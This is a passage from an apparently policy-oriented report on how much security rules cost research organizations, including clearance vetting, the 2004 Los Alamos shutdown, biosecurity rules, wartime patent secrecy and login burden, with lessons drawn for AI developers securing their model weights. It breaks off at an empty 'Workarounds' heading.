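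About 80 percent of workers at the roughly half of government agencies that reported start before the final vetting decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). They start on a preliminary approval based on quick checks, which takes about 24 days for high-risk jobs. This approval doesn't allow them to read secrets. An AI company could probably handle the wait better than a contractor doing classified work, because a new researcher could spend months on older models and public methods before needing to see anything sensitive.

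An employer can also begin vetting when the candidate accepts the offer and have her start work once it ends. This shifts the wait to the candidate, who may take another job. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified people have given up on working for the government rather than go through its vetting, but doesn't estimate how many.

### Working conditions after clearance

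Cleared staff can do classified work only in approved rooms, and they leave their phones outside. If a physicist goes in and out four times a day, and the locker, badge and sign-in take five minutes each time, she loses 20 minutes, or about 4 percent of an eight-hour day. She also has to leave the room to check her messages, which is a nuisance for anyone with small children.

These rooms are slow to set up. Contractors told the March 2026 meeting that getting a secure facility accredited takes 12 to 18 months.

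Classified work generally can't be done at home, but laboratory staff who do other work have more freedom. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), a review of hiring at the nuclear weapons sites, reports that nearly 4,000 of Sandia's roughly 14,000 employees had agreements to work remotely at least some of the time. Some contractors who work inside military units use government-approved kits to reach the Pentagon's Secret network from home, which worried the people who raised it at the March meeting.

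Clearance holders must report close or continuing relationships with foreigners and get approval before private trips abroad. This usually means filling in a quick form, but needing approval discourages last-minute travel. An AI researcher with former classmates and co-authors in several countries would have much more to report than an engineer who has spent a career in one American town.

Laboratory staff also have to submit papers and talks for review before making them public, even when the work is unclassified, so that nobody releases a secret by accident. The delay matters most before a deadline. If a review takes two weeks, a researcher submitting to a machine-learning conference has to finish two weeks early and can't include last-minute results.

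### What the laboratories' hiring figures show

These conditions do not seem to have left the nuclear weapons sites short of staff. GAO examined the contractors that run seven of the sites, which employ about 55,000 people in laboratories and factories. The contractors that tracked staffing levels reached at least 93 percent of their planned staffing in every year GAO reviewed between 2018 and 2022. Between 80 and 93 percent of candidates accepted their job offers. About 5 to 12 percent of the staff left each year, a rate similar to the federal government's, and between a quarter and more than half of those departures were retirements.

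The sites can fill their jobs under strict rules, but officials at three contractors said this took considerable effort, and all six contractors described difficulty recruiting and keeping people. Their most common complaint was pay, since they can't offer the stock options that private companies do. Two said they couldn't offer remote work widely, partly because of classified work. Candidates who turned down offers cited pay, location or hiring that took too long. Security contributes to the last two, because vetting is slow and the work has to happen at the site.

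The figures don't measure whether the sites hired the people they most wanted, because a post filled by a laboratory's third choice still counts as filled. The contractors also set their own staffing plans and can lower them. The federal agency that oversees the sites didn't collect exit surveys, so it couldn't say how many people left because of security rules. GAO later pointed to repaying commuting costs as a way to keep staff (Rorie, 2025, *NNSA could improve workforce retention through commuter reimbursement, GAO says*).

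### Los Alamos after the Wen Ho Lee case

Morale at the laboratories suffered more from how officials reacted to security scares than from the routine rules. In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who had worked there for about two decades. Investigators had suspected him of giving warhead secrets to China, but prosecutors instead charged him with 59 counts of mishandling weapons data, mainly for copying codes from the classified network to an open one and onto portable tapes. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to a single count. The judge apologized for how the government had treated him.

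Asian American academic groups called for a boycott of laboratory jobs, and newspapers reported in 2000 that Asian and Asian American scientists were staying away. Postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after their doctorates, were a particular worry. Many are foreign, they mostly do open research, and the laboratories hire much of their permanent scientific staff from among them.

It is hard to say how much of the trouble in hiring postdocs came from security. Congress had also lowered, from 6 percent to 4 percent for a year, the share of their budgets that the laboratories could spend on research of their own choosing, and those research funds paid for many postdocs. At the same time, internet companies were hiring technical people at high salaries.

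In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and were later found behind a copying machine. Howard Baker, a former senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, reviewed the incident for the energy secretary. They reported serious damage to morale and productivity, and attributed much of it to the investigation that followed. They relied on interviews and did not measure output.

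The Energy Department also began giving lie-detector tests to staff with access to the most sensitive weapons information, which many scientists resented. It asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether such tests work. The council's 2002 report gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Investigating them all would take a great deal of work, and suspending them in the meantime would remove about a sixth of the staff. The same arithmetic applies to software that flags unusual behavior at an AI company, because spies are rare there too.

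### Vetting by a private company

Most staff at AI developers have no government clearance, so a developer that wants similar protection would have to do much of the vetting itself. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a draft scheme for the top level of RAND's scale for securing model weights. They work with a nonprofit task force that took advice from security staff at AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft puts every job into one of five tiers based on how much access it gives to the most important models and infrastructure.

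| Tier | Checks | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background form, periodic criminal record checks | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Background form, closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Give notice of travel, second person approves critical operations |
| 5 | As tier 4, with intensive monitoring | Special rules for handling model weights, restrictions after leaving |

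Each tier adds to the obligations of the one below it. The background form is a private version of the SF-86, and the company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. A company with 1,000 employees would have to rescreen about 670 to 920 of them each year, depending on the tier, whereas the government has mostly stopped scheduled reinvestigations.

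Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company's own vetting is enough against a foreign intelligence service. A company can use only sources open to private employers, so it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, while someone who lies to an employer usually just loses the job. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

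That help would be slow to arrive in a crisis. The task force wants companies to be able to have SL5 protection in place within six months of deciding to, but a Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average. So developers would have to start vetting people before they were sure they needed to.

People also disagree about how many staff the strictest rules would cover. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that they would affect only small groups, because most work at an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights. The draft standard's boundary is much wider. Everyone who uses its isolated network to develop and train models must work from a shielded room, which only tier 5 staff may enter without an escort. If 500 researchers used the network and each escort could watch ten, the company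 would need 50 escorts at a time, or it would have to put all 500 researchers through the vetting meant for the few people who look after the weights.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The draft reduces this risk by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. Staff would still have to give up phones and working from home, but the nuclear sites' experience suggests that many would accept this if the pay were good enough.

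### A workforce with many foreign nationals

A citizens-only rule would do far more damage at an AI company than at a weapons laboratory, which already recruits its weapons staff under one. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, based on where they took their first degree and including those who still work in China. The share is about 38 percent among top researchers at American institutions, and some of that group have since become US citizens. Even so, a developer that required government clearances could lose a large part of its research staff.

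The rules are stricter still for citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. By law, those without green cards may not enter facilities that support the weapons laboratories' work, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory job notice, *SCIF Security Specialist 4*.

Private vetting can include foreigners, but it works worst for them. An American company can't easily check records or interview neighbors in China, and the government there can pressure a researcher's parents even if the researcher has done nothing wrong. American law also generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, with exceptions for jobs that need a government clearance. A developer can therefore keep its foreign researchers and accept weaker vetting, or bring in the government and probably lose many of them.

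The Manhattan Project took the risk of employing foreigners. A citizens-only rule would have kept out the spy Klaus Fuchs, but also Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and became a US citizen in 1944. It would not have stopped the spies Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were born in New York.

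## The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos

In the summer of 2004, Los Alamos stopped nearly all its work to tighten safety and security, and parts of the laboratory stayed closed for months. The shutdown is a natural experiment because other weapons sites went through a much smaller version in the same weeks. It is probably the best-documented case of a research organization suddenly tightening safety and security, although auditors could estimate its cost only to within a factor of three.

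### Two disks and a laser

On July 7, 2004, staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partly blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, first stopped all work with classified disks and drives, then on July 16 suspended all activities except those he considered critical.

Nanos was already worried before that week, according to GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the fullest account of the episode. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. Laboratory officials said that in both July cases employees had ignored the rules and then tried to cover it up.

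Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) reports that Nanos told staff the laboratory's future was in danger and complained of "cowboys" who thought the rules didn't apply to them. The laboratory suspended 23 employees, 19 of them in connection with the disks.

By mid-August, news outlets were reporting that the disks had never existed, and investigators later agreed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for two disks that nobody ever made, and the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the mistake. Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, compared the episode to a false positive in a medical test and said it was better to find a faulty inventory than a missing disk. That is reasonable, since a laboratory with a faulty inventory can't tell a lost disk from one that never existed. Still, one of the two events behind the shutdown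 was a clerical error. The shutdown continued anyway because the laser injury was real and the laboratory had already committed to reviewing everything it did.

### Restarting the laboratory

Laboratory managers and officials from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, divided the work into 384 activities. They rated each by how much harm an accident or security breach could do.

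| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Office work, unclassified computing | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | Late August to November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified removable media | October 2004 to February 2005 |

Low-risk work could resume once supervisors had met each employee individually and the employees had finished some reading and training. Riskier groups had to assess their own hazards, fix the urgent ones and satisfy a board of senior managers and federal officials. The director and NNSA's local manager then had to approve the restart. The riskiest activities also needed an independent review, and no group could use classified removable media again until the deputy secretary of energy agreed. The shutdown officially ended on May 27, 2005, more than ten months after it began.

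Managers could exempt work that was too important to stop. One exemption let the laboratory ship a test assembly of nuclear fuel to France. Without it, officials said, the delay would have lasted several years and added $1 billion in costs. Another exemption let an employee stay in Greece to finish calibrating radiation detectors for the Athens Olympics.

The reviews found 430 safety and security problems that groups had to fix before restarting, and another 3,047, nearly nine-tenths of the total, that they could fix afterward.

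The biggest lasting change was to the handling of classified removable media, such as disks and removable hard drives. Staff destroyed about 15,000 pieces and moved the other 20,000 into 20 vaults, where security specialists had to count them every day. At ten seconds per piece, a specialist would have needed nearly three hours to count the roughly 1,000 pieces in an average vault. In February 2005 NNSA allowed weekly counts instead.

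### Why the cost is known only as a range

The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, while NNSA calculated an upper bound of $370 million. Both figures are estimates, because the laboratory didn't record how much time people spent on the shutdown. Its financial chief said that doing so would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes and training in how to use them, when the priority was to get people back to work. When NNSA later asked staff to reconstruct their time from October 2004, the laboratory replied that this would take 16,104 hours and cost $1.6 million.

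The laboratory and NNSA therefore both worked from payroll. GAO explains their methods with a hypothetical laboratory unit that spends $10,000 a day on labor, with 40 percent of staff time going to low-risk work, 50 percent to moderate-risk work and 10 percent to high-risk work. The laboratory counted only the labor for work that was still stopped, so the unit's daily cost fell to $6,000 once low-risk work resumed and to $1,000 once moderate-risk work resumed. NNSA counted the full $10,000 every day until the last activity had restarted, because it had no reliable way to check who was working on what.

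To turn these daily figures into totals, suppose low-risk work resumes after 20 working days, moderate-risk work after 70 and high-risk work after 140, roughly as happened at Los Alamos.

| Period | Working days | Laboratory's method, per day | NNSA's method, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stopped | 20 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work back | 50 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk work back | 70 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
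| Total | 140 | $570,000 | $1,400,000 |

NNSA's total is about two and a half times the laboratory's for the same unit and shutdown. Most of the difference comes from the last 70 days, when nine-tenths of the work was going on normally but NNSA counted all of it as lost.

The actual estimates were even further apart, by a factor of three, mainly because the two sides also treated support costs differently. Administrators who had returned to work were still supporting research groups that had not restarted. NNSA added about $83 of support costs to every $100 of research labor in fiscal 2004, and the laboratory added none. Including these costs would have raised the laboratory's estimate to about $155 million.

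The laboratory's figure is probably also too low because it leaves out the time of the review board's 15 members, who spent at least four months on the restart. Scientists who couldn't do experiments wrote papers and cleared a backlog of minor projects, and their managers counted this as normal work, although some of it only filled time. But NNSA officials said their own figure was too high. Many employees were back at their normal duties after a month, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005), so the true cost was probably well below $370 million.

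Los Alamos cost about $2 billion a year to run. The lower estimate is about 6 percent of that, or roughly three weeks of operating costs, and the higher is about 18.5 percent, or nearly ten weeks.

Taxpayers paid nearly all of the shutdown's cost. NNSA decided that most of the expense was allowable under its contract with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and moved to refuse only $14.3 million. It also cut the university's management fee for the year to about a third of the $8.7 million available. According to GAO, the agency told its contractors in March 2006 to set up separate cost codes in any future shutdown, which should make the cost easier to calculate.

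### What slipped and what recovered

Los Alamos's computer simulation work is the part of this case most like AI research. The laboratory's supercomputers stayed on throughout, and scientists at Livermore and other laboratories could use them, but Los Alamos's scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September, two months after the shutdown began. The simulation group missed three of its 13 milestones for the year and completed them in November and March. It caught up by doing low-risk work first, working overtime and using the slack in its schedule. It also postponed longer-term work on measuring how far its models could be trusted.

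Other weapons programs slipped by months. The final design review for the refurbished W76, a Navy submarine warhead, came three months late. An important nuclear materials test for another warhead was at least six months late, and the plan for making that warhead's plutonium cores now required fitting 12 months of production into ten. The scheduled commissioning of a repaired X-ray machine, which photographs mock weapons as they implode, moved from September 2007 to March 2008.

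The shutdown also delayed work at organizations that had done nothing wrong. Sandia makes neutron generators, which every nuclear weapon needs, from parts supplied by Los Alamos. It used up its 60-day stock of parts and then could not make 300 generators, at a cost of $75,000 each, or $22.5 million in total. Safety studies at the Pantex plant in Texas ran about three and six months late, mostly because the plant and Los Alamos exchanged the information on classified disks. The Air Force could not talk to Los Alamos engineers about a recalled part in a satellite sensor. The laboratory also flew home visiting researchers who were using its high-strength magnets.

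Basic science suffered least. Individual scientists manage many of those projects themselves, often without critical deadlines, so losing a few weeks did not make the projects late. The scientists still lost that time, which a count of late milestones does not include.

Almost all the major programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, when the fiscal year closed, according to program managers at the laboratory and NNSA, who were also responsible for the recovery. The weapons program had changed only one major delivery date. Programs recovered partly by sending staff to work at laboratories that were still open and partly by doing the most urgent tests first. But some also dropped less important tests and cut the time for analyzing results. That made the schedules riskier, because a surprising result would leave little room for another test or a design change. Test results up to late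 2005 matched the predictions, so the added risk did not seem to have caused problems by then.

### After the restart

In March 2005, while the last activities were still waiting for approval, three workers breathed in plutonium as they scraped paint chips out of a leaking waste tank. *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the record of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing two months later, reports that nobody had measured the radiation inside the tank before work began. It also reports that the technician supervising the workers' radiation safety let them take off contaminated respirators without wiping them down.

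NNSA then checked the roughly 400 fixes that groups had certified before restarting. It found eight that had not been properly completed, although managers had signed off on them. A failure rate of 2 percent is good for a process run in a hurry, but Edwin Wilmot, the agency's manager at Los Alamos, thought about five of the eight belonged to the organization responsible for the tank accident.

An exemption may also have contributed. Bart Stupak, a congressman from Michigan, said the laboratory had told committee staff that the technician received no retraining during the shutdown, because radiation protection counted as an essential program. Exempt programs were supposed to go through the same checks as other programs.

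Scientists grew more hostile as the months passed. In the first weeks, one program manager called the shutdown "a slightly bitter pill" but said people were basically happy to give their views. By February 2005, scientists were using an anonymous blog to gather signatures for a petition to remove Nanos. Wilmot told the hearing that staff felt the restart "was imposed on them." He also thought the laboratory needed to adapt its approach for scientists who ran very small labs and found it onerous to work out for themselves which regulations covered each task. Stupak suggested closing Los Alamos, but the laboratory's supporters dismissed the idea as impractical.

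A new consortium that included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel took over the laboratory in June 2006. Four months later, officials discovered that a contract employee had copied classified information to a USB thumb drive and taken it out of the laboratory, along with classified documents. The vaults and daily counts covered only the media in the laboratory's inventory, so they did not prevent the use of an unlisted drive.

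GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) gives a mixed picture of the following years. The laboratory had cut its classified removable media to about 4,300 pieces and was destroying nuclear weapon parts it no longer needed. But it still stored some classified parts in unapproved containers and had no reliable way to ensure that security fixes were finished, a weakness the tank accident had also exposed. GAO counted 57 recent incidents in which classified information had leaked or might have leaked, 37 of them in the most serious category. The energy secretary had ordered further corrections in July 2007. The laboratory planned to finish them by the end of 2008 but had no plan beyond that, so GAO doubted they would last.

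The number of incidents is hard to interpret, since staff may report more after a scandal and GAO gave no comparable figure for the years before 2004. Still, the shutdown seems to have done much more to fix the problem it targeted, badly controlled disks, than to change people's habits.

### Whether tightening early would have cost less

Aschenbrenner and Cale would expect a sudden shutdown like this one to do more harm than gradual tightening. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will eventually find the risk of theft unbearable and demand a crackdown. Companies would then have to adopt extreme measures "from a standing start."

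Cale's short post *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer) gives more specific advice for the meantime, recommending preparations that researchers would barely notice. A company could install the cables for an isolated network without switching it on, or find out, with employees' consent, which websites they rely on and look for replacements. It could also test a secure way to work with model weights and let people go back to the old way while it fixes their complaints, which it would not have time to do in a crisis.

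The other weapons sites provide the best evidence for this view. On July 23, 2004, the Energy Department ordered every site with the most sensitive classified media to stop using them until it had accounted for each piece. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks, and together they reported costs of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia. Los Alamos did not open its last media vault until late January. Sites that already kept their disks in order only had to count them. Michael Kilpatrick, who ran the department's independent inspections, told the House hearing that Los Alamos had to design a new system for managing its disks because it had an especially large number scattered across many places.

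This comparison is imperfect, because the department also imposed stricter terms on Los Alamos than on the other sites, including the daily counts. The $13.2 million is mostly the sites' own estimates, and it covers only work with disks, while the Los Alamos figures cover the whole laboratory. GAO could not separate the cost of disk work at Los Alamos from its other costs. The difference in time is still large, and disorder that had built up before the crisis explains at least part of it.

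The history of Los Alamos's disks also supports gradual change. The laboratory had more than 80,000 of them in 2003. After some went missing late that year, it got rid of about 45,000 by moving their contents onto secure networks, without stopping work. The shutdown removed 15,000 more, and another 15,700 or so went in the following years as the laboratory consolidated, so only about a fifth of the total reduction happened during the shutdown. The first disks to go were probably the easiest to give up, but an organization can do this sort of work in the background. Los Alamos could have built the vaults that way too, and tested the procedures on a few willing groups before moving everyone's disks.

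However, Los Alamos had already tried gradual improvement for years without success. Jerry Paul, NNSA's second-ranking official, told the hearing that reviews over the previous ten years had found many of the same problems. The laboratory had written plans to fix them but never fully carried out those plans. Shortly before the shutdown, NNSA's local manager had discussed smaller stoppages, one facility at a time, but the two sides had not agreed on anything. The realistic alternative to a rushed crackdown may be ten years of unfinished plans, rather than the careful preparation that people who recommend starting early usually assume.

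Early rules also slow research in every year they apply. If a set of rules slowed Los Alamos by 10 percent, the figure Aschenbrenner used as an illustration, the laboratory would lose about $200 million worth of work a year. At that rate, its losses would match the cost of the shutdown after seven months on the low estimate and after 22 months on the high one. An organization that adopted such rules three years before it needed them would lose more research than Los Alamos did in the shutdown, unless the rules also prevented thefts in those years. Cale's preparations therefore look much better than adopting the full rules early, because they save time later and take researchers almost no time now.

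Safety was also at least as important as security in the decision to stop work, and many of the problems that reviewers found had nothing to do with secrets. A late crackdown doesn't have to stop everything at once. In 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed one training run and let smaller research continue. The Los Alamos figures therefore show only the cost of halting work for review, which is one of several ways to tighten security late.

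In other respects Los Alamos was better placed than an AI developer facing a sudden government order would be. Its weapons staff already held clearances and its buildings already had secure rooms, while the developer would have to wait many months for both. The government paid most of the bill, and no competitor was racing Los Alamos to the same product. The lab's warhead programs could make up three months with overtime and a reduced schedule, but an AI company that lost three months while its rivals kept working might not catch up.

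## Measured effects of security rules on output

Los Alamos could estimate the cost of its 2004 shutdown only to within a factor of three because it had not recorded how people spent their time. Some researchers have avoided this problem by counting papers, patents and logins, which are recorded anyway. None of them studied weapons designers or traders. The closest studies cover laboratories that handle dangerous germs, inventors during the Second World War, and staff at a government science agency.

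### Papers per dollar in pathogen research

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States, killing five of them. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that kept the bacterium, but the list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory had to register only if it had sent or received samples since 1997. Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. Any laboratory with a listed pathogen or toxin had to register, restrict access to people with a legitimate need, and submit their names and fingerprints for a government check. The law barred some people from access, including users of illegal drugs.

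Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new rules. They counted papers, excluding review articles and others that the rules would not affect, and divided the total by research funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover. The paper counts below come from Morse (2015), *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, and the costs are calculated from those counts.

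| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (no new rules) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

An anthrax paper cost nearly six times as much after 2002 as before. Papers on *Klebsiella*, which the new security rules did not cover, also rose in cost by about half. After adjusting for that rise, an anthrax paper cost about 3.7 times as much and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much. The increase may have been smaller for Ebola because laboratories already had to handle it under the strictest safety conditions, so the new rules added less work.

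Even the adjusted figures probably overstate how much security rules reduced output. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after 2001, but funding grew faster. A field whose budget suddenly grew tenfold would struggle to publish ten times as many papers under any rules. Morse also objected that the researchers had not looked at what kind of work the money funded. Experiments on monkeys in a high-containment laboratory cost far more than experiments in a dish, and a shift toward them would raise the cost per paper even without security paperwork.

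Morse was not neutral, since he worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the rules, and had co-chaired the committee that designed their first version. His is still a good objection. Another of his objections, that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, seems weaker. That trend should have affected *Klebsiella* research as well, so the comparison already allows for it. The headline of The Scientist's 2010 news story on the study, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, is stronger than the numbers justify.

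Other evidence shows that the rules did hinder some research. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of researchers working on the listed pathogens said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, which directly lowers papers per dollar. Over 20 percent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. When Dias and her colleagues interviewed scientists, nearly all complained about paperwork, and they described exchanges of organisms, especially with foreign partners, as slower and more tedious. A larger share of published researchers left the field than left *Klebsiella* research. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, which suggests that some people avoided the subject as well as the dangerous material.

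In a later survey, 93 percent of scientists said the government should regulate these pathogens. It is unclear how much the rules improved security. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but there is no comparable figure for the years before the rules, and a person with some training can find many of the listed organisms in nature.

A ratio of papers to dollars also leaves out laboratories that gave up the research, since they neither spend money nor publish. Pierre Goossens, an anthrax researcher at the Institut Pasteur, describes this problem in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (2024). France adopted some of the strictest pathogen rules in the world. Scientists had to declare, track and lock up any sample that might contain a stretch of anthrax DNA longer than 500 letters. At first the rules could even cover a purified molecule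 found in every living cell, if it came from anthrax. Many laboratories chose not to take on the tracking, and France lost part of its collection of samples.

In 2015 the Institut Pasteur ended its anthrax research, which went back almost 120 years. Goossens doesn't say why, and he didn't measure what was lost. He worries mostly that future scientists will have to rediscover unwritten knowledge, such as how to grow the bacteria well. Such a loss would not appear in any count of papers for years.

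### Patents under wartime secrecy orders

A better natural experiment comes from the US Patent Office, which ordered about 11,200 patent applications into secrecy during the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced what happened to the inventions and the firms behind them. When an examiner thought an application touched on national defense, technical staff from four wartime agencies reviewed it. If one of them recommended secrecy, the office stopped processing the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. The inventor could not appeal, and by 1941 disclosure could bring up to two years in prison. The orders covered roughly one application in 25 overall, but at the peak they covered more than half in fields such as radar and synthetic rubber.

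The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders on November 30, 1945, so an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from the spring of 1945 for a few months. Gross couldn't simply compare secret inventions with open ones, because officials had picked out the important inventions, which later patents cited more than one and a half times as often as typical ones. Instead, he compared each secret patent with open patents from the same year and technical class, and then used the differences in how long patents were secret to check whether long secrecy left a patent further behind than short secrecy did.

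Among firms without contracts from the main wartime research agency, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. A citation is a later patent's reference to an earlier one, usually made because the examiner noticed that the two were related, so it is a rough sign that somebody built on the idea. Most of the gap came from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and it faded after that. Other people seem to have picked up the ideas eventually, but a generation of follow-up inventions was missing.

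Secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations of the contractors' patents. Contractors had the government as a customer and could ask for permission to show a secret invention to others who needed it, especially military suppliers. This resembles the arrangement at Los Alamos, where scientists could talk to each other inside a strict security perimeter. Gross found no clear effect on citations when he combined contractors with other firms, so the result depends on separating the two groups.

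Gross also looked at whether firms kept patenting in the fields where they had received secrecy orders. The figures below are percentage-point changes, relative to the early 1930s, in the chance that a firm filed any patent in such a field. They compare a firm whose wartime applications in the field had all become secret with a similar firm that had almost no secret applications there.

| Period | Firms without research contracts | Contractors | Small firms |
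|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1950 | −40 | +12 | −67 |
| 1951–1955 | −38 | +9 | −65 |
| 1956–1960 | −26 | +3 | −40 |

The contractors' figures are within the margin of error. The other effects are large and lasted long after the orders ended. Small firms, defined here as those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, presumably had few other fields to fall back on when they could not sell their inventions. Gross also searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from open patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946, a difference that had disappeared by 1949.

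Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped patenting. Gross thinks they cut research instead, because a switch from patents to trade secrets should have been more common among large firms, which changed least. His count of follow-up inventions omits those patented before 1947, when the Patent Office began printing citations. His records identify only about three-quarters of the secrecy orders, though this should make the effects look smaller. The fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war, so he couldn't say whether the country as a whole invented less.

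The secrecy orders protected the secrets. New technical words from secret patents hardly spread until 1945, then suddenly became more common in books and other patents.

Gross measured what was lost by hiding results from everyone outside the firm. The orders didn't slow engineers' own work or stop them from talking to colleagues. Weapons laboratories and trading firms never meant to publish their main secrets, so they have already accepted most of this loss, much of which falls on people elsewhere who would have used the ideas. His results are most useful as a warning about what happens when an organization used to showing its work to outsiders suddenly can't.

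More recently, economists have studied cases of greater openness, including libraries that gave inventors better access to patent documents and a law that made the Patent Office publish applications sooner. According to Gross, such studies find that openness increased local patenting, citations or licensing. Some legal scholars doubt that patents teach anyone much, because lawyers write them to disclose as little as possible. Secrecy orders are much rarer now, at about one in 5,000 applications between 2005 and 2015, so there is less to study.

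### Twenty-three logins a day

Passwords and screen locks take much less time than a laboratory inspection, but everyone deals with them every day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for other agencies, studied how they affected its own staff. In *Authentication Diary Study*, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) had 23 volunteers, most of them researchers with a background in computer science, record every time they had to prove their identity over 24 hours, then interviewed them.

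Participants recorded 528 logins and similar checks, or about 23 each. About 9 percent went wrong, usually because someone mistyped a password. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) used standard timings of typing and recall to estimate that entering a username and password takes about ten seconds, or about four with a password manager, which stores passwords and fills them in.

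Twenty-three logins at ten seconds each take just under four minutes, or 0.8 percent of an eight-hour day. Although this is little time, the staff complained a good deal, mostly about the interruption. Some said that they had logged in and then forgotten what they meant to do. If it took an average of two minutes to get back to work after each login, the daily loss, including the logins, would be about 50 minutes, more than 10 percent of the day.

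Nobody measured the recovery time, so the actual time lost could be anywhere between those two figures. Sasse and colleagues cite research suggesting that switching tasks can hurt concentration for 20 to 30 minutes. That can't apply to every login, because 23 interruptions of 20 minutes would fill almost the whole working day. Many logins probably come at natural breaks, such as the start of the morning, and take little time beyond the typing. The logins that disrupt work most are those that interrupt difficult thinking, for example when a computer locks after 15 minutes without a keystroke while its user is reading or working on paper.

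Some of the losses never appeared in the diaries because people had rearranged their work to avoid logging in. A few had refused a government laptop because its encrypted drive required an extra password. On business trips nobody could reach them by email, and colleagues waited days for answers. Others stopped working from home in the evening. One said that a good idea at home now usually had to wait until the next day, because a few minutes of work didn't justify the trouble of connecting. Some said they had dropped new ideas because pursuing them would mean a battle with security.

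The sample was small and the participants chose to take part, so people who were annoyed by passwords may have been more likely to volunteer. Several were surprised that they logged in less often than they had thought. Some didn't record logins outside work, so the real number was probably higher than 23. The study is also more than ten years old, and fingerprint and face recognition have since replaced many passwords, but new equipment doesn't help much when the old rules stay in place. Four participants already used fingerprint readers, but their underlying passwords still expired every 90 days, and they had trouble remembering them because they rarely typed them.

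### The compliance budget

The NIST staff behaved much as an earlier theory predicted. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. *The Compliance Budget* concludes that people weigh the trouble a rule causes them against the benefit they see in it, for themselves and for the company. Each person will put up with only so much trouble, and past that limit, called the compliance budget, they stop following the rules.

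The theory implies that each rule leaves staff with less patience for the others. Staff who must change their passwords every month may be less willing to follow a more important rule, such as keeping code off personal computers. A security manager should therefore prioritize the rules that protect the most and remove small annoyances, even those that take only seconds. On the NIST figures, moving everyone from typed passwords to a password manager would save about 2.3 minutes a day per person, or 38 hours a day in an organization of 1,000 people. It might also make staff more willing to accept more important rules.

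The idea of a compliance budget comes from a few interviews, and nobody has worked out how large the budget is. It probably varies a lot between people and jobs. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the theory, stresses that the trouble people think a rule causes matters more than the time an outsider could measure. This fits the NIST study, where several volunteers had expected to log in more often than they did. Explaining the purpose of a rule may therefore work as well as making it faster to follow.

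### Workarounds

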